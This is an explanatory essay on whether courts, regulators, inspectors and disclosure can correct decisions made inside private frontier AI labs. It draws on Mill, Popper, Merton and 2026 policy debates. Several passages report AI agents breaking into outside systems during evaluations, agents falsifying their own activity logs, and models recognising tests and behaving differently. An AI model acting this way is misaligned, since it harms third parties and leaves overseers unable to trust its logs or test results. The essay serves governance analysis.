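# Whether Democratic Error Correction Reaches Private Frontier AI Labs

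## The argument from free inquiry and what correcting an error requires

The free-inquiry argument is that democracies should lead in advanced artificial intelligence because open science, a free press, elections and courts let them find and correct their mistakes. But most frontier AI research in democracies happens inside a few companies, called frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they publish only part of their work. The argument therefore applies to AI only to the extent that journalists, legislators, judges, government testers and outside evaluators can learn what a lab has decided and get a bad decision changed before it does harm.

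### Where the argument comes from

The argument is much older than AI, and its classic authors took care to state the conditions it needs. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *On Liberty* (1859). He asked why human opinion and conduct are on the whole sensible when most people judge most questions badly, and answered that human errors are "corrigible". People correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", and need both because somebody has to work out what the experience means. Facts and arguments also have no effect until somebody brings them to people's attention. Mill concluded that we may rely on human judgment only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand".

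Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity to try, and assuming it true in order to stop others from refuting it. A person who does the latter, he argued, has no rational assurance of being right. Mill was arguing against censors, and a lab that keeps its test results private doesn't stop anyone from publishing the claim that its model is dangerous. But Mill cared about the opportunity to contest an opinion, and critics without the test results have little opportunity to contest the lab's safety claims, even though they are free to try.

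Karl Popper carried the idea from opinion over to government. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, proposed dropping the old question of who should rule and asking how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He had put it more broadly in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes: how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". Voters don't have to be wise for this to work. They have to live through a government's term, feel the effects, and know whom to blame. (This last requirement was one of Popper's reasons for preferring two-party systems to coalitions.)

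Popper's mechanism works slowly on AI labs, because voters judge a decision only after it has had its effects. It also doesn't reach the people who made the decision, since voters can dismiss a minister but not a chief executive. Schneier and Sanders (2025) draw this contrast in *How to build AI for democracy*, where they argue for publicly built AI on the grounds that public bodies, though they can be corrupt too, "at least offer electoral means of public control". Voters can control a private lab only through a law, or through an official who has some power over the company.

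Popper recommended what he called piecemeal reform for policy between elections. A government changes one institution at a time, watches what happens and adjusts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that a planner who changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Rulers who are hostile to public criticism make this problem worse, because they lose feedback on how the plan is going.

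The standard text for science is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the sociologist Robert Merton. He wrote that scientists hold each other to four norms, which are judging claims by impersonal criteria, treating findings as common property, disinterestedness, and organised scepticism. He called secrecy "the antithesis" of the norm of common property. He attributed the apparent rarity of fraud in science to "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts" who could verify results, since he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. He expected experts to start abusing their authority over laypeople where control by qualified peers breaks down.

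Merton already saw that the sharing norm conflicts with commercial research. He wrote that the norm is incompatible with treating technology as "private property", and he cited an 1897 American court decision that allows an inventor to withhold knowledge of an invention from the public. He was also cautious about democracy's role in science. Kings and a tsar had founded or chartered several of the great scientific academies, and he assumed only provisionally that a democratic order gives science room to develop.

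Popper traces scientific objectivity to the "public character of scientific method", meaning free criticism plus experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. The blog idiolect reproduces the passage in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). Publication alone would not bring frontier AI up to this standard, because few outsiders could afford the computing for a frontier training run even if they had the full recipe.

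The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson joined the political and scientific strands in "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006), which compares three models of how democracies come to know things. The first is the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The second is a theorem that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able individuals. Anderson preferred the third, John Dewey's model, in which a policy is a kind of experiment and citizens report back on how it went. She thought it better accounted for citizens' diversity, the way discussion and voting affect each other, and feedback such as periodic elections and protests. Her case study was community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less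 than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

In *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, Festenstein describes a broad coalition of sceptics who doubt that democracy should be valued for its contribution to knowledge. Some of them want to keep truth and politics well apart. The sceptics mostly dispute what justifies democracy, so the case for democratic leadership in AI can probably survive their objections. That case needs only the claim that democracies correct mistakes better than other systems do.

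### The premise that usually goes unstated

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who build advanced AI will make serious mistakes and will fail to notice some of them.
2. Others are more likely to find and fix those mistakes where they can criticise freely, check the work, and remove or overrule whoever is responsible.
3. Democracies protect these freedoms and powers better than other states do.
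4. So, other things being equal, it is better for democracies to lead in AI.

The conclusion follows only if the people who are free to criticise can see what the builders decided. In the settings Mill and Merton had in mind, this condition was met almost automatically, because the opinion or result under attack was usually already in print. But a frontier lab can make a decision with large public consequences and record it only in an internal document.

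OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law dated 2 June, is a useful statement of the argument because it comes from a lab and includes the missing premise. OpenAI writes that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to develop powerful AI responsibly, partly because of "the ability to course-correct through representative government". The missing premise is in the next sentence, which says that effective governance "requires visibility" into how frontier capabilities are evolving. OpenAI later concedes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), which it considers potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

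OpenAI therefore treats visibility as something governments still have to build. Under the blueprint, labs would publish safety frameworks and reports, and independent auditors would check their compliance every year. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable ones before public release. Certified assessors would also periodically review progress towards self-improvement and internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model is ever released.

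The proposal has limits. Labs could redact trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential. The duty to report critical safety incidents would cover only deployed models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. OpenAI also writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving each deployment decision to the developer, unless publicity is enough to discipline a lab. Perhaps it sometimes is, because a lab would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its response, and ignoring a public warning has consequences.

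OpenAI's October follow-up, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, comes close to Popper's piecemeal reform. In it, OpenAI proposes that policy develop "openly and repeatedly", with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as experience accumulates. This seems sensible, but it depends on that experience becoming known outside the lab. The June blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal framework exists, ending the parallel trials that OpenAI itself praises. OpenAI's August initiative, *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, offers oversight bodies expertise and tools for overseeing the government's use of AI, not decisions inside companies.

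### What a lab decides

Five kinds of decision are at issue: what to train, how to use a model internally, when to release it, which incidents to count as serious, and which safety rules to relax. Outsiders are much more likely to notice some of these decisions than others.

A release is the easiest lab decision for outsiders to notice, because customers get the model and journalists and researchers can try it. Training plans are harder to notice. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that there is reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The lab is the first to judge whether a planned training run would come near such a limit, and it does so with information that outsiders mostly lack.

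A lab's internal use of its own models may be the hardest use for outsiders to see. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Such a system could shape the next generation of models for months before anyone outside the lab used it.

How a lab classifies an incident is important. A lab that files an episode as an ordinary bug sees no duty to report it as a serious incident, and nobody outside learns that there was a classification to dispute. In the same post, OpenAI calls for common incident-reporting protocols, which would at least give outsiders a definition to hold a lab to.

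Relaxing a safety rule can be a deliberate trade of some risk for some benefit. Altman has said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the freedom to use it as they choose. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, citing a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Altman could be right about the trade, since societies accept some deaths from cars and medicines. But Austin could challenge his view only because he had stated it in public. If he had made the same trade in an internal memo, neither she nor anyone else outside the company would have replied.

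### Four steps, and how they multiply

In this report, error correction has four steps. Somebody detects a mistake, and somebody discloses it to people outside the group that made it. Those people then contest the decision, which means arguing from evidence that it was wrong and getting an answer. Finally, somebody with the power to remedy the mistake does so. An outside institution's reach is how far it can carry out these steps for a decision made inside a company.

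Suppose a lab lets a new model write code for its training systems and, to save time, switches off a monitor that it promises in its published policy. An engineer notices and tells a regulator. The regulator asks for the logs, and the lab replies that another safeguard covered the risk. The regulator isn't persuaded, and orders the lab to turn the monitor back on and review the code the model wrote in the meantime. This process can fail at any point. The engineer may never look, or may be too afraid of losing her job to speak. The regulator may have no right to the logs, or no power to order anything.

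Now give each step an 80% chance of succeeding once the steps before it have succeeded. (The numbers are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.) The chance that all four succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

so a system in which every part works four times out of five corrects fewer than half of its errors. One bad step does even more harm. If disclosure succeeds only 20% of the time and the rest stay at 80%, the total falls to about 10%, and perfect detection would lift it only to about 13%. Better testing inside a lab therefore adds little to outside correction as long as the results stay inside.

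Labs presumably find and fix most of their own mistakes without the full sequence, so the outside route matters for mistakes that a lab misses or has some reason to leave alone. The calculation allows only one attempt, but a story that one editor turns down may run somewhere else. A second complete attempt, independent of the first, would raise the 41% to about 65%, though it would take more time.

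Independence matters for detection too. If two detectors each catch half of all errors and work independently, both miss a given error a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 75%. Suppose instead that both rely on the same company document, such as the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. If half of the errors show up in the card and both detectors spot all of those, each still catches half. But they catch the same half, so together they catch only 50%, and adding more readers of the card would not raise that total.

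If a newspaper article, a Senate hearing and an academic critique all rest on a lab's own account, they amount to one check on the lab rather than three. The Condorcet jury theorem has the same weakness, since its result depends on voters judging independently. An engineer with access to the logs, or an evaluator who runs her own tests, provides evidence that another reader of the lab's account cannot.

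### The time available

A correction also has to arrive before the damage is complete. The timing condition is

time to detect + time to decide + time to remedy < time until the harm is done

where deciding includes disclosure and contest. If it takes two weeks to notice a mistake, three months to argue about it and one month to carry out the remedy, the total is about four and a half months. That is fast enough for a harm that builds over a year, and useless against one that is complete in six weeks.

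In the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that elections, deliberation and legal procedure can keep working if crises and technical breakthroughs come much faster than institutions can process them. This forecast may be wrong about the speed, but OpenAI expects something similar. It writes in the June blueprint that self-improvement will create governance challenges that existing institutions "are not equipped to address".

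Labs and governments can also lengthen the time until harm. A lab that first releases a model to a small group gives critics extra weeks to find problems. Small reforms, which Popper preferred, have a similar effect because they usually do their damage slowly enough for somebody to notice. But some errors leave no time for correction afterward. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, no court can be confident of recovering every copy, so the only useful correction is one made before the theft.

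It also matters who loses when an institution is slow. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a lab may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the statutory deadline, so slow testing favours release. If the model had to wait for the test, delay would hurt the lab and its customers, and the lab would have a reason to help the testers finish. Both rules apply only when a lab releases a model, however. A lab can start using a model internally without announcing it, and outsiders may not know there is anything to evaluate until the model has been in use for some time.

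## The case that existing institutions reach the labs, and the case that they do not

People disagree about how much it matters that outsiders cannot see how a lab uses its models internally. Some think it matters little, because courts, regulators and customers respond to what a company does to other people, and a company that expects to be penalized for its mistakes has a reason to look for them itself. Others think a lab makes the important choices before anyone outside is affected, and that no outsider can stop it from making them.

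### Judging companies by their effects

In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026), the libertarian writer John Chisholm argues that general law covers conduct and harm whatever technology a company used, so "there is no AI exemption". Negligence law applies both to companies that build AI and to companies that use it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices deceptive claims about AI, and fair-lending statutes cover lending by algorithm. His examples include a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, and could decide the case without knowing how the chatbot worked.

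Chisholm also thinks courts learn better than legislatures. Thousands of judges each deal with a real dispute, and the law adjusts as cases come in, whereas a broad statute written during a scare may lock in early guesses. He adds that regulators have lopsided incentives. A drug agency faces hearings if it approves a drug that kills someone, but nobody can point to the victims when it delays a drug that would have saved people. An agency with the power to stop AI models would presumably be overcautious for the same reason. Chisholm still accepts rules made before any injury occurs, provided legislators name the danger and show why current law falls short.

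US federal policy has been close to this position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations*, published in March 2026, urged Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout wants much more law than that, but she relies on the same mechanism. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she objects that AI companies are asking for a special regulator, immunity from antitrust law and an end to state rules, when the threat of ordinary liability already deters companies from building dangerous products. She thinks this threat works largely through investors, because capital markets "won't fund products that carry high liability". Lawsuits have also revealed risks that regulators missed, for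 example when failure-to-warn suits forced drugmakers to disclose them. And a company that wins over one federal agency can still be sued by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. Teachout wants to "radically strengthen" these tools, with better laws for whistleblower suits, and to add new safety laws.

Customers give labs another reason to look for their own errors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains this incentive well, although it mostly argues that outsiders lack control over the labs. A hospital has to answer to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so each can adopt an AI system only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions. A lab that can show who checked the system, and who could have stopped it, should therefore sell more. But if buyers don't ask for this evidence, the lab bears the expense of the checks without gaining sales.

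Some evidence suggests that labs check themselves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is very critical of voluntary safety commitments but grants that labs have invested more in safety than any law required, and that several have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three break-ins and later a fourth. Defenders of existing institutions would predict this kind of self-correction. But Anthropic searched after a rival's problem had become public, so a lab's willingness to search may depend on someone else's disclosure.

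### Whether the threat of a lawsuit is enough

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's Sam Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Hawley distrusted the idea of an AI agency because, he said, industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat alone is powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

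Marcus reprints this exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He supports liability but objects to people who use it as an argument against regulation, such as the investor Joe Lonsdale, who did so in an interview, and the White House adviser David Sacks, who promoted the interview. Commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. Marcus quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who points out that cars, drugs and financial services have government standards, verification and incident investigation as well as liability. According to Marcus, Hawley now favours both liability and regulation.

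Hawley was right that a slow lawsuit can still change a decision today, provided that executives expect it. What matters then is the size of the bill they expect. A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of a precaution with

chance of harm × chance that a court makes it pay × the smaller of the damages and what it can pay

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI legal services, describes a "judgment-proof problem" and cites the legal economist Steven Shavell for the point that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has $100 billion and that a planned training run has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the lab can pay at most $100 billion, so even if a court is certain to find against it, its expected payment is only $1 billion,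 and it won't spend $2 billion to remove the risk. If the victims can prove their case only half of the time, the expected payment falls to $500 million.

That paper focuses on early-stage companies, but the frontier labs are far richer. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic would soon file to raise an expected $100 billion from the public at a $2 trillion valuation. Liability could therefore deter labs from causing quite large harms. It is less effective against catastrophes, partly because a lab's valuation would probably collapse after one, leaving less money to compensate the victims.

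Insurance fills some of the gap. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. Coverage helps victims, but it makes labs more careful only if insurers charge careless labs more. To do that, insurers have to know which labs are careless, so they face the same problem of seeing inside the labs.

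Anthropic's flotation also poses a problem for Teachout's claim about investors. Olson finds it odd that a company whose leaders think their product might destroy humanity is preparing what could be the largest public offering ever. When four leading labs endorsed a possible pause in September, stock markets fell, and investors seem to have feared a slowdown more than a lawsuit. Teachout answers that technology investors got used to thirty years of Section 230, a statute that shielded internet platforms from ordinary negligence and product claims. That is plausible, but it means her deterrent depends on legislators and courts first restoring the law she says they weakened.

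### Decisions that come before the harm

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They must also answer for it if they fail to act. Warning, auditing and publishing are not enough. The researchers argue that in frontier AI, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Labs build and decide, governments can regulate only inside their borders, and independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop".

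Staff at a lab may make hundreds of decisions before a release, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A court hearing an injured customer's case may never examine those decisions.

Product liability law can sometimes reach the labs, though. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product liability cases have long admitted a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it knew of a danger. An engineer who writes a risk memo therefore has to consider that a jury could read it later, which may make her take the risk more seriously or may make her write less down. The memo comes out only if someone has suffered a harm they can sue over.

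Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a project, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who checks the decision from outside, and what power do they have if they disagree?
3. What happens once AI systems help to build new ones faster than anyone can check them?

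An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else could measure, and a way to stop deployment that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. (A lab that has done neither may pass by admitting it.) A reply that the lab's safety committee carefully reviews every internal deployment would fail on all four counts. A passing answer would name an executive who has been able to halt any internal deployment since 1 March, and say that she has reviewed forty, changed six after objections and halted none, and that outside observers watched a trial shutdown in May. Under this test, the six changes matter most, because frequent stops could mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that the lab keeps making bad proposals.

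They ask labs to start by publishing such answers, since a lab can do that alone without revealing its models' capabilities. Contracts that let an outside supervisor halt certain actions would come later, and legislation would come last. They concede that a contract "will not hold the unwilling". They also disclose an interest, as three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

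A defender of existing institutions could reply that a formal power to stop things guarantees little. One of the paper's own examples supports this. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Chisholm worries that regulators will stop too much, but this case suggests that they may also stop too little, even when they have everything they need. That is a good reason to want a stopping power that someone has tested, though a test under calm conditions is only limited evidence of whether an official would use the power against a company worth trillions.

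### Letting executives set the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that labs in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the US coordinate with China. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, believes Amodei is sincere but still objects to him setting the terms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them if they become inconvenient. He also sees a limit to Amodei's sincere concern, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Voters cannot dismiss Amodei, however good his intentions.

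Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If investors in Anthropic match that salary, the evaluators depend on the people whose company they are checking. If nobody matches it, an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff and earns a fifth as much for the same work will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

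Private monitoring has a somewhat better record in banking than Karpf suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, before the United States had a central bank, New York banks supervised one another through a shared clearing house. It inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published the results, and could suspend or expel those that did badly. So supervision can work without a government, but the clearing house had the power to expel its members, and Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The voluntary promises have also shrunk somewhat. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judges that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

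Distrust of the executives extends beyond people who want more regulation. Olson quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who does not want "a few humans in control of intelligence" and thinks Amodei's plan would be good for Amodei's business. Sacks has repeatedly dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture, in which the leading companies would shape the rules in their own favour, and has argued that a slowdown they arranged could preserve their lead. Olson expected this distrust to delay oversight of any kind, and in the meantime the same executives go on making the decisions.

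Karpf's remedy is close to Teachout's. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that if governments strictly enforced liability for AI companies whose products hack websites, the companies would slow themselves down. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive. So Karpf accepts that institutions can control labs through the effects of their products but, unlike Chisholm, he denies that they are doing so now.

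### Whether seeing inside would be enough

If outsiders can't see into the labs, the natural remedy is disclosure. Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, proposes standard documents for AI models, similar to nutrition labels, with stricter requirements for riskier systems and audits for the most powerful ones. These would give citizens and legislators the information they need to oversee the technology while letting companies keep their code private. Kwon adds that secrecy is risky for industry too, citing the opaque mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, which led to laws that many in finance thought too restrictive.

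Rost thinks disclosure works only up to a point. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six requirements from political theory. Three of the arrangements appear below: the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, and the labs' voluntary safety commitments.

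| Requirement | What it asks | FDA | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Are there public reasons that the people affected could accept? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strong | Failing | Strained |
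| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest level that can do the job decide? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Does oversight survive if one part breaks? | Strained | Strained | Failing |

The labs fail on accountability because they choose what to disclose, and no outside body can make them justify their decisions or penalise them. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, in ways that some outsiders thought weakened it, no external body could demand a justification. The ratings date from April 2026, before the September pledges, which could give outsiders better information but do not give anyone the power to impose consequences.

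The labs' rating of "strained" for corrigibility looks generous, because Rost gives them credit for correcting their own systems although the question is about external power. Rost admits that another rater might reasonably choose "failing".

Rost argues that disclosure would help outsiders assess COMPAS more than it would help them assess a frontier model. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model that trade secret law protects. If a court forced its owner to publish the method, any reviewer with statistical training could assess it. A frontier model is harder to assess because it may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with an accuracy approaching 80%. An evaluator with the model's weights and training logs might still not know how it will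 behave in ordinary use. Rost adds that disclosure cannot help much where a lab writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because no outside overseer exists to receive the information.

Legislation could create the missing overseer, and Rost agrees that mandatory regulation could fix the labs' weakness on corrigibility. Test recognition is a worse problem, since it would mislead a government tester as easily as a private one. But it limits what outsiders can learn about a model, and much of what they want to know is about what people did, such as when a lab began using a model internally, who approved it, and whether the monitors were on. A more capable model doesn't make these facts harder to understand, but it may make them harder to record. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents falsified their own activity logs during OpenAI's evaluations.

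Rost concedes that a regulator can order a system to shut down without understanding its internal architecture, which helps the defenders of existing institutions. Rost rates the FDA "strong" for corrigibility partly because it can recall a product. Rost also can't tell whether oversight weakens because the systems are more capable or because the labs' commitments are voluntary. The visible trend across the cases depends heavily on including those commitments, and the ratings are Rost's judgment alone, offered as hypotheses for other raters to test.

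### How much time there is

Institutions that respond to AI's effects need those effects to arrive slowly enough for them to act. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI transforms society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Two of the three developed the idea earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, institutions have years to notice a bad use of AI while hospitals and banks are still adopting it.

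Kapoor and colleagues write that institutions are a source of stability but need "serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond only to harms that depend on adoption. Thieves can copy a model before any hospital has bought it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during the company's own training and evaluations. Its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw attention to this delay of about two months, which occurred even though the engineers had full access. An outside institution would normally start investigating later and with less information.

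The disagreement matters most for self-improvement, because a lab could use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for anyone else to change. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test it regularly as models improve. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by the frontier agents they tested, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But AI could speed up a lab's research a good deal before it can write an acceptable paper alone, by taking over the checkable parts of the work, such as coding, and leaving the rest to people.

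### What evidence could settle

The claim that outsiders can only warn is the easiest of these to check. Anyone with the contracts and statutes could look for a person outside a lab who has the authority to stop a training run or an internal deployment, and a single example would refute the general claim. It is harder to find out in advance whether that person would use the authority, as the Swiss case shows.

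The claim that liability makes labs careful is also empirical, but most of the evidence would be inside the labs. A researcher would look for a decision that changed because a lawyer or insurer objected. Precedents from cars and drugs are encouraging for harms that recur and leave many identifiable victims, but they are weaker evidence about a harm that happens once and causes more damage than the company can pay for.

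Rost gives two examples of what would count against the argument. In the first, commercial secrecy is the only obstacle to overseeing a highly capable system, so forcing disclosure fixes the problem. In the second, accountability and corrigibility stay strong even though the system is far more capable than its overseers.

On timing, Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. No particular ratio between the two is correct, and a long review can still be bad. But if build times kept falling while review times did not, and labs started on the next generation with serious findings about the last one unresolved, it would be hard to argue that institutions had enough time.

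Under the non-domination requirement, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a lab that always decided well would still owe the public a say, because the people affected would depend on the lab's goodwill. Chisholm's approach has no such requirement and lets a company make its own choices, while the law holds it responsible for the harm they cause. No measurement could settle this disagreement. Someone who agrees with Pettit could accept every favourable finding about the labs' conduct and still want an outsider with the power to overrule the labs.

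## Three proposals for closing the gap

People who want outsiders to have more say over frontier labs disagree about who those outsiders should be. Some would let a few qualified inspectors see a lab's secrets and tell the public what they concluded. Others would have labs publish their methods and release their models' weights, so that anyone could check the work. Still others think information isn't enough, and want citizens, employees or the state to share the power to decide.

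### Inspection in confidence

The usual model for inspection is banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as a right to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level, look at a product before it goes on sale, and require changes if something worries them. For AI, Wills proposes a law that would forbid a company to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and could then ask for more information or sit in on meetings. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

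The plan covers internal deployment, which most outside institutions miss. Wills expects supervisors to learn of capability gains that a lab hasn't announced, and to monitor how the lab uses its own models. If a lab switched off a monitor it had promised to run, a supervisor with the logs could order the lab to turn it back on without waiting for an engineer to come forward. All four steps of error correction can therefore, in principle, happen through confidential inspection, because disclosure only has to reach the supervisor.

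The labs have their own reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise defines an audit as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information".

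But bank supervisors have enforcement powers as well as access, as Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, points out in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report relaying CNBC. Examiners can tell a bank to stop a line of business, restrict its growth, force out managers or close it, while Anthropic's evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks that if the company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their findings, the result looks like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

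Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating labs pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no lab pays its own inspectors. A concern would go to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. A supervisor outside the chief executive's control could stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. Without this power to stop work, inspection would still improve detection and some disclosure, but the lab would have the final say.

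An industry could also police itself under government supervision. Lawfare describes how FINRA, a private body of American securities brokers, writes and enforces the industry's rules while a government agency supervises it. Stanger (2026) reports in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that in July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. She calls the plan far better than improvised intervention but expects it to fail, because companies that create their own overseer also decide what it may review and for how long.

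### When a secret is legitimate

Even with a powerful inspector, the public cannot see what the inspector sees, and defenders of confidentiality need to explain why citizens should accept that. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the best-known explanation for government secrets in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He started from the dilemma that citizens cannot evaluate some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). If the police announced where they would look for smugglers, they would catch none, so a public that wants smugglers caught has a reason to let the police keep the plan secret.

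Thompson still limited what officials may hide. Mokrosinska (2018) writes in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that Thompson asked whether the secrecy was necessary and whether it met a test he called "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The content may stay hidden, but the decision to hide it and the rules behind that decision must be public so that people can challenge them.

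If a lab finds that its model gives useful help with a pathogen and leaves the details out of its risk report, it can still pass the test. The report must state that a biological test result is missing, why, for how long, who decided, and where someone could appeal. The lab fails if it omits the result without saying so, or if it redacts the passage under criteria that nobody outside the lab has seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose much the same rule for their records of lab decisions. The supervisor would read each record in full, and the public would get a summary that states why anything was left out and for how long. The existence of a record could never be classified, even if its contents were.

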